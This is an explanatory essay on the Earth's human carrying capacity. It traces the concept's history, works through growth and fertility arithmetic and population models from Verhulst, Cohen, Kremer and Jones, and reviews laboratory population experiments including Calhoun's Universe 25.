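# How many people civilisation can support, and how long their numbers can grow

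## What carrying capacity means for a human population

The Earth's human carrying capacity is the largest population it can support indefinitely under stated conditions of technology and living standard. Ecologists apply the same idea to animals and write it as K. About 8.3 billion people were alive in July 2026, according to JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese agricultural research centre. Growth is slowing, and the United Nations expects the total to level off at around 10.2 billion by 2100. Estimates of how many people the Earth could support are much less settled. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen reports in *How many people can the Earth support?* (2017) that they run from under 1 billion to more than a billion billion billion. Cohen adds that they have spread further apart over time, whereas one would expect estimates of a constant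 of nature to converge.

Much of the disagreement goes back to the idea itself, which began as a way of taxing ships.

### From ships' cargo to people

The geographer Nathan Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity* (2008), traced the phrase to an 1845 United States government report on foreign trade. The Republic of Texas had begun charging steamboats duty on their carrying capacity, meaning the cargo they could take, instead of their registered tonnage. The difference mattered for steamboats because fuel and fresh water took up so much room. Carrying capacity in this sense was a fixed number that a shipbuilder could work out from the design.

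By the 1880s, writers on Australia and New Zealand were using "carrying capacity" for livestock. One complained in 1886 that rabbits had ruined the "stock-carrying capacity" of New Zealand. Another estimated in 1889 that the driest Australian land could carry one sheep per square mile for each inch of yearly rain. American range managers adopted the idea, and Aldo Leopold, who worked in the US Forest Service's grazing office in 1914–15, extended it to wild game. One case he tried to explain was the Kaibab plateau in Arizona, where deer numbers surged after a hunting ban and the killing of wolves, then collapsed in the mid-1920s. Biologists still dispute the causes. In a 1933 textbook, Leopold treated carrying capacity as a property of a piece of land, and taught managers to raise it by finding which kind of food or cover was short and supplying more.

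Around 1940 William Allan, a British official in Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), applied carrying capacity to people by estimating how many each kind of land could feed under existing farming methods. Between 1942 and 1945 the colonial government moved about 52,000 people out of districts whose populations exceeded his estimates. Those districts were crowded partly because the same government had taken farmland for white settlers, not only because of the limits of the soil. In his popular book *Road to Survival* (1948), William Vogt applied carrying capacity to whole continents and judged nearly all of them overpopulated. In 1953 the ecologist Eugene Odum used the term for K, the ceiling of an S-shaped growth curve. His best evidence came from fruit flies and flour beetles in laboratories, and he warned against using the curve to predict human numbers unless one was sure that the environment's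 capacity would stay much the same.

Sayre thinks this history left the concept with a problem that has never been resolved. A fixed K is elegant but describes no real population, and if K is allowed to change whenever the population does something unexpected, no observation can count against it. Sayre accepts that limits exist but thinks they are seldom static or easy to quantify.

### What people choose

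Cohen objects more specifically to treating human populations like deer populations. A common way to estimate carrying capacity is to divide the largest possible harvest by the smallest adequate ration. Soil and rainfall affect the harvest, but so do irrigation, credit, trade and farmers' education. The ration depends on what people will accept as well as what their bodies need. In 2015–16, by Cohen's figures, people ate only 43% of the world's cereals; animals ate 36%, and the rest went mainly to industry. The whole crop held enough energy for 10 to 12 billion people, if they had eaten it directly. The same fields can therefore support quite different numbers of people, depending on how many want meat. Cohen also points out that populations often grow fastest where food is scarcest, which is hard to reconcile with the view that food supply determines how fast populations grow.

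The original concept may not describe even animals well. Animals also alter their surroundings, and so change their own capacity, as Cohen told Casey (2021) in *What Is the Carrying Capacity of Earth?*.

Even so, "the finiteness of the Earth guarantees that a ceiling on human numbers exists," Cohen says in Rockefeller University's 1996 press release *How Many People Can The Earth Support?* But the objection does rule out a single number that holds whatever people do. An estimate of K means something only when its author says how people would live, with what technology, and for how long.

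### Stocks, flows and overshoot

The term "carrying capacity" often refers to either of two quantities. The *maximum population* is the largest number of people who could be kept alive, whatever their living standard. The *sustainable population* is the largest number who could live at a stated standard without running down the resources they depend on. The gap between the two depends on how comfortable that standard is, and on whether people live from stocks, which can run out, such as coal, or from flows, which renew themselves, such as sunlight.

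Suppose a desert town lives on groundwater. Rain refills the aquifer each year with enough water for 1,000 people, and the aquifer also holds old water equal to what 100,000 people use in a year. With good pumps, 3,000 people can live there for 50 years without going thirsty, because the old water supplies the 2,000 people the rain can't. The town's carrying capacity is still only 1,000, because that is how many people the rain can supply indefinitely. With 3,000 people, the town is in *overshoot*, which means its population is larger than its resources can permanently support and depends on using up a store.

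In the same example, two inventions can both look like progress at first but have different long-term effects. A better pump lets more people live in the town for a while but empties the aquifer sooner. A farming method that halves each person's need for water raises the sustainable population to 2,000.

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, argue that the world resembles the town, with fossil fuels as the old water. In their view, fossil fuels explain why people live longer and fewer children die even as demand exceeds what ecosystems regenerate. Whether such a stock is enough depends on how long it has to last. Cohen (2024), in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, remarks that there will be plenty of oil for the next five years but, with current technology, very probably not for the next 500. Whether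 that makes today's population unsustainable depends on whether flows such as sunlight can replace the stocks before they run down. Unlike the town, which has no second source of water, the world may have a second source of energy, though soil and species are harder to replace.

### Malthus, Condorcet and three positions

The debate about carrying capacity is older than the term. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population keeps doubling (1, 2, 4, 8), while its food supply at best grows by a constant amount (1, 2, 3, 4). If the population doubled every 25 years, after 225 years it would have grown 512-fold and the food supply only tenfold. Because a population cannot outgrow its food supply for long, he reasoned, its growth must be limited by hunger, disease and war, or by couples putting off marriage for fear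 of poverty. He concluded that extra food mostly ends up feeding extra people rather than making the poor better off.

Malthus was replying in part to the French philosopher Condorcet, whose book had appeared three years earlier. In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, Condorcet expected science to produce more food from less land. He asked whether population might still one day outgrow the means of existence and bring recurring calamity, but he thought that day was very remote and might never come. If it did, he expected people to understand by then that their duty to future generations was to give them happiness and not merely life. They would have dropped "the puerile idea of filling the earth with useless and unhappy beings", in the Modern History Sourcebook's translation. Malthus answered that population had pressed against the means of existence throughout history.

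Three positions have grown out of this exchange, two of them already visible in Condorcet.

The first view is that scarcity limits population. Its defenders need not predict famine next year. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that most measures of well-being are near their historical best, but hold that the harm from overshoot has been delayed and grows with every year that overshoot continues.

Others hold that invention has been raising the limit for so long that nobody should treat today's limit as fixed. The economist Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, describes modern resource constraints on well-being as "limited and declining", and argues that a shrinking, ageing population would weaken the ingenuity and public finances on which sustainability depends. This argument concerns living standards in a world with roughly today's population, and does not establish that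 the limit can keep rising for thousands of years.

The remaining view is that growth ends because people choose small families, well before any physical limit stops them. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity probably fell below replacement fertility in 2026. They find that the recent decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, a pattern that wealth alone would not predict. They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have none.

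These views are harder to tell apart than they sound. A couple who stop at one child because housing is expensive have made a choice, but they have also run into a shortage. A population could level off at 10 billion because it is approaching a ceiling or because people want fewer children, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

### The arithmetic of growth

A population's growth rate, r, is its yearly births minus deaths, divided by its size (leaving migration aside). At a constant rate, P people become P × (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> after t years. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage rate, so a population doubles in about 70 years at 1%, 35 years at 2% and 700 years at 0.1%.

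A population growing at 1% a year doubles a little over 14 times in a thousand years, which multiplies it by about 21,000. Starting from 8.3 billion, it would reach some 174 trillion people, more than one for every square metre of land. At 0.1% a year, the same increase would take about 10,000 years. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding's general conclusion that any positive rate of growth, however small, eventually brings a population to an unacceptable size.

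Even if technology raised the Earth's carrying capacity a thousandfold, a population growing at 1% a year would use up the gain in about 700 years. Each further doubling of capacity would allow another 70 years of growth. Growth could continue at that rate only if carrying capacity also kept rising by 1% a year.

### Births and replacement

Whether growth continues depends on how many children people have and how many of those children survive. The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year. *Replacement fertility* is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1 where few children die. The *net reproduction rate* is the number of daughters per woman who survive to childbearing age. When it stays below 1, the population eventually shrinks.

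If 1,000 women have a total fertility rate of 2.1, they have 2,100 children, of whom about 1,025 are girls, since slightly more boys than girls are born. If 25 of the girls die before adulthood, 1,000 remain to replace their mothers, and the net reproduction rate is 1. If one girl in five dies, 820 remain and the rate is 0.82. Women would then need nearly 2.6 children each to hold the population steady.

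This is why the world needs somewhat more than 2.1 children per woman, and why experts can disagree about whether it has already dropped below replacement. *Human Extinction* (2025), a demographic paper, lists three current estimates of world fertility, from 2.2 to 2.29. Even a clear fall below replacement would not stop growth at once, because past high fertility leaves a large generation of young women, whose children can outnumber the deaths among smaller, older generations for decades.

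When fertility stays below replacement, population decline compounds. With a total fertility rate of 1.35 and low mortality, each generation of women is about 64% the size of the one before, and after ten generations, roughly 300 years, about one person remains for every 80 at the start. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) gives a fuller calculation in which fertility settles at 1.35 and world population falls from a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084 to 2 billion by 2200 and about 10 million by 2500. A birth rate may not hold for four centuries, so the calculation illustrates what the rate implies more than it forecasts the future.

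How long population growth lasts matters more for humanity's long-run future than how fast it is in any one decade. Over a century, growth of 0.1% a year turns 8.3 billion people into 9.2 billion, and growth of 1% turns them into 22 billion. Over a thousand years, the slower rate gives about 23 billion people, while the faster one gives about one person for every square metre of land.

How long a population lasts also affects how many people ever live. In the desert town, 3,000 inhabitants for 50 years amount to 150,000 years of human life. A town of 1,000 that lasted 1,000 years would amount to a million years.

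## Equations in which people use up their limits or raise them

Growth at a constant rate follows a single short equation:

dP/dt = rP

P is the number of people, and dP/dt is the number added each year. The growth rate, r, stays the same however many people there are.

The size of a population probably affects how fast it grows, an effect called *density feedback*. The feedback is negative when crowding slows growth. It is called *facilitation* when a larger population grows faster, for example because more people think of more ways to produce food. People who think scarcity limits population rely on negative feedback, and people who think invention keeps raising the limit rely on facilitation, but both often leave the mathematics unstated. Richerson and Boyd argue in *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup* that explicit models would make the debate clearer, and propose starting with the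 logistic equation.

### Verhulst's fixed limit

The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838. He multiplied the growth rate by a term that shrinks as the population fills its environment:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

K is the carrying capacity, so P/K is the share of it already in use and 1 − P/K is the share still free. Now r is the growth rate of a population too small for crowding to affect it, as the University of Bologna's *Logistic Model* explains.

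Suppose the desert town described earlier has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and r is 2%. With 100 inhabitants, nine-tenths of the capacity is unused and the town grows by 1.8% a year. With 500 it grows by 1%, or five people a year, which is the most it adds at any size. With 900 it adds fewer than two. Plotted over time, the population follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 1,000. If 1,500 people lived there, the term in brackets would be −0.5 and the town would shrink by 1% a year.

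Verhulst's equation has no term for the old groundwater that could support a town of 3,000 for decades, so in the equation the town starts shrinking at once, by 4% a year. The logistic curve therefore cannot describe a population that overshoots its limit by using up a stock, which is what most worries people who think the world is overpopulated.

The University of Idaho's course notes on wildlife populations, *WLF 448*, list the assumptions behind the logistic curve: the carrying capacity, K, never changes, each extra individual lowers the growth rate by the same amount, and crowding takes effect without delay. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson later dropped the last assumption and made growth depend on the population's size some time earlier. A population can then pass K before crowding stops its growth. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012), in *Extreme events in population dynamics with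 functional carrying capacity*, describe the result as a logistic curve with oscillations on top.

The constant K has caused the most trouble in applying the logistic equation to the world's population. In the twentieth century the biologist Raymond Pearl and others used logistic curves to predict a series of upper limits, and humanity passed each one without pause, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021). Pearl may have estimated a fixed limit badly, or the limit may have moved. The logistic equation cannot be used to tell which happened, because it assumes that K is fixed.

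### Cohen's moving limit

In a 1995 paper in *Science*, Joel Cohen let people change K. He took up a remark by President George Bush that every human being represents "hands to work, and not just another mouth to ...", which Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, quotes in a worksheet for mathematics students. Cohen wrote two equations:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c × dP/dt

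The population grows as long as there is room for more people, given by K − P. Each additional person changes the carrying capacity by c people. Cohen called c the Condorcet parameter, after the philosopher who expected science to keep raising the limit. According to Grinnell College, which offers students a spreadsheet of the model, the most realistic value for humans is between 0 and 1, so that an extra person raises the limit by less than one person. If c is negative, each extra person lowers the limit, perhaps by using up resources. A value above 1 might apply where people are more productive together, as when doctors who work with other doctors cure more patients.

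Suppose the population starts at 1 billion and the carrying capacity at 2 billion, so there is room for 1 billion more. If c is 0.5, the billion people who fill that room create room for another half a billion, who create room for a quarter of a billion, and so on. The additions come to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 billion, and the population levels off at 3 billion. If c is 0.9, the additions come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 billion, and the plateau is 11 billion. In general, for any c below 1:

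plateau = P<sub>0</sub> + (K<sub>0</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − c)

where P<sub>0</sub> and K<sub>0</sub> are the starting values. If c is −0.5, the population still grows at first, but the limit falls to meet it and they settle at about 1.7 billion.

The plateau is very sensitive to c when c is close to 1. Raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the plateau from 11 billion to 101 billion. To predict the plateau, we would have to know c very precisely, but Golosovsky (2018) points out in *Models of the World human population growth* that nobody can measure even K directly.

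When c is exactly 1, each additional person takes up one place and creates another, so the remaining room, K − P, stays the same. The growth rate is then constant, and the population grows exponentially.

When c is above 1, people create room faster than they fill it. The arithmetic is simplest when c is 2. With the same starting values, K is then always twice P, so the room is always equal to P, and Cohen's first equation becomes:

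dP/dt = rP<sup>2</sup>

The growth rate is now proportional to the population. Suppose it is 1% a year when there are 1 billion people. The population reaches 2 billion after 50 years, 4 billion after another 25 and 8 billion after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 100 years. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date in this way is called *hyperbolic growth*.

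The exponent doesn't need to be as high as 2. Yukalov and colleagues give the general solution for dP/dt = gP<sup>m</sup>, which reaches infinity at a finite time whenever m is greater than 1:

t = 1/[(m − 1) × g × P<sub>0</sub><sup>m−1</sup>]

With the same initial growth rate of 1% a year and m = 1.1, the population in the formula becomes infinite after 1,000 years instead of 100. No real population can become infinite, so human numbers must stop following a hyperbola before the date the formula gives.

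### How fast families can fill the room

Biology is one thing that would end faster-than-exponential growth. Cohen's first equation is Verhulst's without the division by K. Miller notes that this makes no qualitative difference when K is constant, but it matters a great deal when K moves. In Verhulst's version the growth rate can never exceed r, because the free share of the environment can't exceed 100%. With Cohen's moving limit added to that version, c = 1 no longer gives exponential growth, and the population eventually grows by roughly the same number of people each year. In the example with c = 2, growth is only exponential, at half of r.

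Hyperbolic growth therefore needs two conditions. People must raise the limit by more than they use, and the population must be able to grow as fast as the limit rises. The second condition cannot hold for long, because human populations have a maximum rate of natural growth. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, puts that maximum between 1% and 10% a year.

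A model that Golosovsky reviews includes both stages. Verhulst's equation describes births and deaths, and the carrying capacity grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. While invention is slower than the rate at which people can multiply, the population stays close to its limit and follows the hyperbola. Once invention becomes faster, the population grows exponentially at r and falls further and further below the limit.

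### When each newcomer adds less

Cohen expected c, the number of people each extra person makes room for, to fall as the population grows, because each newcomer has a smaller share of the world's resources to work with. He therefore tried c = L/P, where P is the population and L is a fixed number of people. When he fitted the model to past population figures, he set L at 3.7 billion. By this formula, each extra person created room for almost 15 people about two thousand years ago, when the population was 252 million, and for exactly one when it was 3.7 billion. At today's 8.3 billion, each creates room for less than half a person.

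The same equation gives growth that speeds up for centuries and then slows, without any outside event. The carrying capacity rises by about 2.6 billion each time the population doubles. When there were few people, that was far more than the number each doubling added, but a doubling from 4 billion to 8 billion adds 4 billion people, and later doublings add even more. With the starting values in Miller's worksheet, population and carrying capacity meet at about 15.5 billion, about 50% more than the population the United Nations expects for 2100.

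The timing of the modern surge depends on how far the carrying capacity exceeded the population two thousand years ago, which no historian can estimate to within a million people. In the worksheet, the margin is only 789,000 people. Halving it would delay the surge by about 135 years and leave the plateau almost unchanged.

Stutz also objects that in Cohen's version, a growing population adds less and less to the carrying capacity but never reduces it, so any gain is permanent. Stutz adds a negative effect of consumption, which grows faster than the population and represents depleted resources and conflicts over land. Once the population passes a certain size, each extra person lowers the carrying capacity.

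Yukalov and colleagues study such damage more generally, including damage that acts after a delay. In some of their cases the population booms and then crashes, or dies out within a finite time. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the harm from overshoot has been delayed, which would fit such equations better than Verhulst's, in which a population never grows past its limit.

The limit could also rise for reasons unconnected with the number of people. In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) combined two S-curves. The population follows Verhulst's equation, while the limit K rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as a new technology spreads. A population can then level off twice, once under the old limit and once under the new one. Meyer and Ausubel applied the model to England and Japan, with one change of limit in each, and reported that both cases appeared to support it.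 This support is fairly weak, because a curve with two steps has enough adjustable numbers to fit most histories in which growth paused and resumed. The model also can't be used to predict whether there will be a third step.

### Kremer: more people, more ideas

Cohen's c has no theory behind it. The economist Michael Kremer offered one, in which people raise their own limit by having ideas. His *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until it has used up the gains from technology.

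He began with production. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the number of people P and a fixed amount of land. Counting all the land as 1 unit, this is:

Y = A × P<sup>α</sup>

Because land is fixed, α is less than 1, and doubling the number of workers less than doubles the output. Kremer puts land's share of output at about one-third, a generous estimate, which makes α two-thirds. Income per person is then A/P<sup>1/3</sup>, so if A stays the same, it halves when the population becomes eight times larger.

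Next, Kremer assumed that a population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Economists often call this level subsistence, though it need not mean bare survival and can differ between countries. An invention that doubles output doubles income per person at first. The population then grows until it is eight times as large and income per person is back where it started. This is the *Malthusian regime*, in which extra output supports more people and income per person stays near subsistence. Population here grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms.

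The other half of the theory concerns where technology comes from. Inventing a better plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer wrote this as:

growth rate of A = g × P

where g measures how inventive each person is. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, it follows that:

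growth rate of P = 3 × g × P

This is the same hyperbola as in Cohen's model with c = 2. A bigger population invents faster, and its inventions support more people, who invent faster still.

The theory applies to the whole group of people who share ideas, however slowly the ideas spread, so it doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented. He also tested the theory on regions that had no contact with one another.

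Crowded, poor people may have little chance to invent anything, so Kremer let inventiveness rise with income. If a population grows eightfold for some reason unrelated to technology, income halves. Total invention then falls only if each person becomes less than one-eighth as inventive, which would require inventiveness to rise faster than the cube of income. Kremer doubts that it does, but if he is wrong, a government that encouraged births might slow invention. The effect of poverty on invention matters less over the long run, because in the Malthusian regime income keeps returning to the same level.

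Another objection is that ideas may get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population is proportional to P<sup>2/3</sup> instead of P. Population still grows faster than exponentially, so this prediction doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find.

The economist Ester Boserup had proposed a different link between population and technology, in which people adopt new methods when the old ones can no longer feed them. Kremer thinks this is hard to reconcile with history. If need were the main cause of invention, people should have put less effort into new technology as they grew richer, but income and the pace of invention rose together.

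### How the hyperbola ends

In the theory so far, population adjusts instantly to new technology. Kremer then limited the speed of adjustment, which is enough to end the Malthusian regime. Suppose the number of surviving children per family limits population growth to 2% a year. Population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income from rising, so it can keep up only while technology improves by less than about 0.7% a year. A growing population eventually improves technology faster than that, and income then keeps rising.

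Kremer's last assumption is that people at high incomes have fewer children as they grow richer, because parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more. Under this assumption, population growth speeds up, peaks and then falls, though nobody is short of food. If population growth among very rich people falls to zero quickly enough, numbers can level off while technology continues to improve. If it stays above zero, numbers rise without limit, and if it goes below zero, the population heads towards extinction.

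In this model, scarcity holds incomes down for most of history, while invention raises the number of people who can live at those incomes. Eventually people choose to have small families, which stops population growth. People who disagree about whether scarcity, invention or choice matters most may partly be talking about different periods.

Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina made education the brake. Golosovsky gives their equation:

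dP/dt = r × P × S × (1 − literate share of the population)

S is surplus output, the amount each person produces beyond subsistence. More surplus allows faster population growth, but it also speeds up the spread of literacy, and population growth stops when everyone can read, however much food there is. The equation relies on the strong tendency of better-educated women to have fewer children. Golosovsky finds that it reproduces the rise and fall of population growth, but not the slowdown in surplus growth that happened at the same time. In the model, surplus keeps rising indefinitely. This mismatch is a reason to doubt that literacy explains the whole change.

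### Jones: ideas from a shrinking population

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones started from the same ideas equation as Kremer, in which knowledge grows at a rate of g × P, and let the population, P, fall by a constant percentage each year.

Suppose a population of 8.3 billion shrinks by 1% every year, forever. These people and their descendants will live about 830 billion years in total, the same as 8.3 billion people living for a century. If each year of life contributes equally to progress, all future progress will equal a century of progress at today's pace. With incomes now growing by 1% a year, a century of growth multiplies them by about 2.7. Income per person would therefore approach about 2.7 times today's level but never pass it, while the population dwindled to nothing. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

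The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones uses two sets of values that fit case studies of research. In one, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas at any given level of knowledge. In the other, some people duplicate each other's work, but the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly. The table gives the ceilings calculated from his formulas, assuming incomes initially grow by 1% a year.

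| Assumption about ideas | Final income if population falls 1% a year | Final income if population falls 0.5% a year | Years to get halfway there at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never get harder to find | 2.7 times today's | 7.4 times today's | about 250 |
| They get harder, with no duplicated work | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 85 |
| They get harder less quickly, with some duplicated work | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 133 |

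If technology stops improving at 2.7 times its present level, then in Kremer's production equation the carrying capacity at any given income stops rising at about 20 times its present value, though by then hardly anyone would be left alive.

The Empty Planet outcome depends most on the assumption that the population never stops shrinking. If it levelled off at 1 billion, or even 100 million, the total years of life still to come would be infinite, and so would total progress, though it might be very slow.

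Jones also assumes that people do not become more inventive. A 1% yearly rise in the output of ideas per person would cancel out a 1% yearly fall in population. Jones names automation and artificial intelligence as possible ways for progress to continue with fewer people. Moving people into research would help only for a time, because the share of people doing research can't go above 100%. A tenfold increase in that share would make up for about 230 years of population decline at 1% a year.

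Jones's result also depends on assumptions about births and deaths. He acknowledges that medicine might one day reduce mortality to zero, so that the population could grow despite low fertility. Groups with many children might also become a larger share of the population, and he gives the example of the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where fertility has exceeded seven children per woman in recent decades. His result is too optimistic in one respect, because he assumes that people never lose knowledge. If they forgot it at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall.

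Jones then asked what birth rate would be best. Parents in his model care about their own descendants but ignore how those descendants' ideas would benefit everyone else, so they have too few children. In his main example the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, while the best rate would be growth of 1.16% a year. If society waits too long to change course, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because when there is a great deal of knowledge and few people, the extra ideas from one more child are worth too little. With his numbers, it becomes too late when productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year, some 250 years from now.

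That advice depends heavily on the model leaving out land. Growth of 1.16% a year could not continue on Earth for even a thousand years. The omission matters less for the Empty Planet result, since a shrinking population is unlikely to run out of space.

The economist Samuel Kortum (2022) questioned how bad the Empty Planet would be in a set of slides replying to Jones, also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*. He finds it wistful to imagine the last million people on Earth, but writes, "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". If the population shrank by 1% a year, it would take about 900 years to reach a million. The equations can't settle whether that future is a bad one, because the answer depends on whether we value the number of people who get to live as well as how well they live.

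### Different causes, the same curve

These models are useful because their conclusions follow strictly from their assumptions, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong. Cohen's equations lead to a plateau in population if each extra person always adds less room than he or she takes up, by at least some fixed margin. Jones's equations lead to a ceiling on knowledge if ideas come only from people and the population keeps shrinking without people becoming more inventive.

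A good match between a model and past population figures doesn't show that the model's assumptions are right. Kremer worked out a rival to his own theory in which technological growth speeds up by itself, regardless of population size. With suitable parameter values, the rival produces the same hyperbolic rise in population. Because population figures couldn't rule it out, Kremer rejected it using evidence about technology. In the rival model, each doubling of technology makes technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and nothing like that acceleration followed.

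A levelling-off at 10 billion would also fit several models. Verhulst's equation produces it if K is 10 billion, and Cohen's example, which starts with 1 billion people, produces it if c is eight-ninths. In Kremer's model it could happen because rich families chose to have about two children. A sudden increase in the food supply would help to distinguish these cases. The population would start growing again in Verhulst's and Cohen's equations, but in Kremer's model families that were already rich would have no more children than before.

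## Experiments with animals and people in closed environments

Biologists can suddenly increase the food supply of small animals to see which equation fits, which nobody can do with all of humanity. The animals' generations also take days or weeks instead of decades. According to a list of such experiments by NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, the ecologist L. B. Slobodkin found in 1954 that food set the carrying capacity of water fleas. The number at which they levelled off rose in a straight line with their food supply.

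### Flies in bottles, microbes in tubes

Raymond Pearl, whose upper limits for human numbers repeatedly proved wrong, had more success with fruit flies. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Populations have growth limits* describes a classic experiment in which he put different numbers of breeding pairs into bottles. Each female produced fewer offspring in a more crowded bottle, which is negative density feedback in its simplest form. He also grew flies in bottles of several sizes, and NIMBioS reports that the final population depended on the space available. The flies ate yeast growing on a jelly in the bottle, and a wider bottle usually holds a wider surface of jelly, so it is hard to separate the effect of space from that of food.

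The Russian biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), described two ways to feed a population in a test tube. An experimenter can add food once and wait until it runs out or waste builds up, or can replace the liquid at regular intervals. Gause thought regular replacement was closer to nature, where sunlight arrives at a steady rate. Strictly speaking, only a tube with regular replacement has a carrying capacity, because animals living on a fixed stock of food eventually starve.

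Much of Gause's work was on *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal just visible to the naked eye. Five of them in half a cubic centimetre of liquid multiplied to about 375 within a week and then stopped increasing. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that he grew three species on bacteria and yeast, and that each reached a stable level when grown alone. The logistic curve fitted the rise well but the plateau only roughly. Stewart Calculus, a textbook website, plots one series in which Gause measured the animals by volume. In the version that calculus textbooks print, the fitted plateau is 64 units, but the readings from the fifth day onwards range from 47 to 76.

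Gause's yeast populations also followed S-shaped curves, levelling off at about 13 and 6 units of volume for the two species. The yeast stopped growing while there was still sugar left, because the alcohol it produced had poisoned it. A population can therefore reach a limit before it runs out of food. Waste also affected *Paramecium*. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that one species multiplied faster while another tolerated waste better.

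By the 1940s the logistic curve had fitted the population growth of yeast, diatoms, flour beetles and other organisms. *Analysis of Population Development in Daphnia at Different Temperatures*, a paper on water fleas, states that no population study under controlled conditions had shown any other kind of growth curve. Its own water fleas were an exception at 25°C, where their numbers rose and crashed repeatedly.

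This record made the logistic curve credible, but the experimenters had largely guaranteed the result. They kept the container, the temperature and the food supply constant, so K was constant too, and the fruit flies had no way to raise it. The experiments show that crowding slows growth when nothing else changes, but they don't test Cohen's or Kremer's models, in which the population changes K.

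### Universe 25

John B. Calhoun, an ecologist who spent most of his career at the US National Institute of Mental Health, studied what limits a population that has plenty of food. In 1947 he put five pregnant rats into a quarter-acre pen in Maryland that he calculated had room for 5,000. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2008), a history of his work, reports that the population levelled off at 150 and never exceeded 200 in two years.

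Calhoun's best-known enclosure, Universe 25, went differently. *Death Squared* (1973) describes how he put four pairs of white mice into a pen 2.57 metres square in July 1968. The pen had no predators, and its walls were too high and smooth for the mice to escape over. It had 256 nest boxes, each with room for 15 mice, so he expected nests to run short only above 3,840 mice. The pen could supply enough water for 6,144 mice and enough food for 9,500.

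The first litters arrived after 104 days. The population then doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620 on day 315. Growth then slowed abruptly, to a doubling every 145 days. The population peaked at 2,200 around day 560. No mouse born after day 600 survived, and the last conception was at about day 920. By the spring of 1973 every mouse was dead, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

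The mice had not run out of anything Calhoun supplied, and even at the peak a fifth of the nest boxes were usually empty. He began his explanation with the surplus young, which leave or die in the wild but here survived and had nowhere to go. By day 315 there were 470 immature mice and only 150 adults, who already held all the good territories. Young males who failed to win a place huddled in the middle of the floor and attacked one another. Territorial males had so many rivals to drive off that they gradually stopped defending their ground. Nursing mothers took over the fighting, and also attacked their own young and drove them out before weaning.

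Mice that grew up this way never learned to court or to care for young. Some males, whom Calhoun called the "beautiful ones", did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves, and had perfect coats because they never fought. In a smaller pen that he ran at the same time, he examined 148 females at a median age of 334 days and found that only 18% had ever conceived. Most normal females would have had at least five litters by that age.

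The mouse population of Universe 25 kept shrinking even when the enclosure was nearly empty, whereas in Verhulst's equation a population that drops below K starts growing again. If Calhoun was right, crowding had permanently damaged the mice that grew up in it. The equations of Yukalov and colleagues come closer to this result because they include delayed damage, and in some of them the population goes extinct.

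### Why few researchers treat the mice as a forecast

It is far from certain that crowding alone killed Universe 25. The essay *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* found only two partial replications by other people, and neither population died out. In 1966 Kessler started with 16 pairs from four strains, and the population grew until each mouse had less than three square inches, compared with about 4.6 square inches of floor at the peak of Universe 25. Kessler's mice had few surviving young, but their numbers stayed stable, and they bred again when he moved them somewhere less crowded. In 1971 Hammock's mouse population levelled off at a low density, with high infant mortality but no other signs of breakdown.

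The essay suggests disease or inbreeding as other possible causes. Inbreeding is plausible, since all the mice in Universe 25 descended from four pairs of a laboratory strain. Disease is harder to judge. The essay says Calhoun never checked for it, but he reports taking bacterial cultures when the population was densest and finding no epidemic organisms. Those cultures would not have detected a virus.

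Calhoun (1973), in *From Mice to Men*, also reports that the manufacturer of the feed used in his earlier rat experiments had quadrupled its vitamin A content without his knowledge. When he compared the two diets, crowded females on the richer one were 55% less able to raise their litters to weaning. Some of the poor mothering he had seen in crowded rats may therefore have been caused by the feed.

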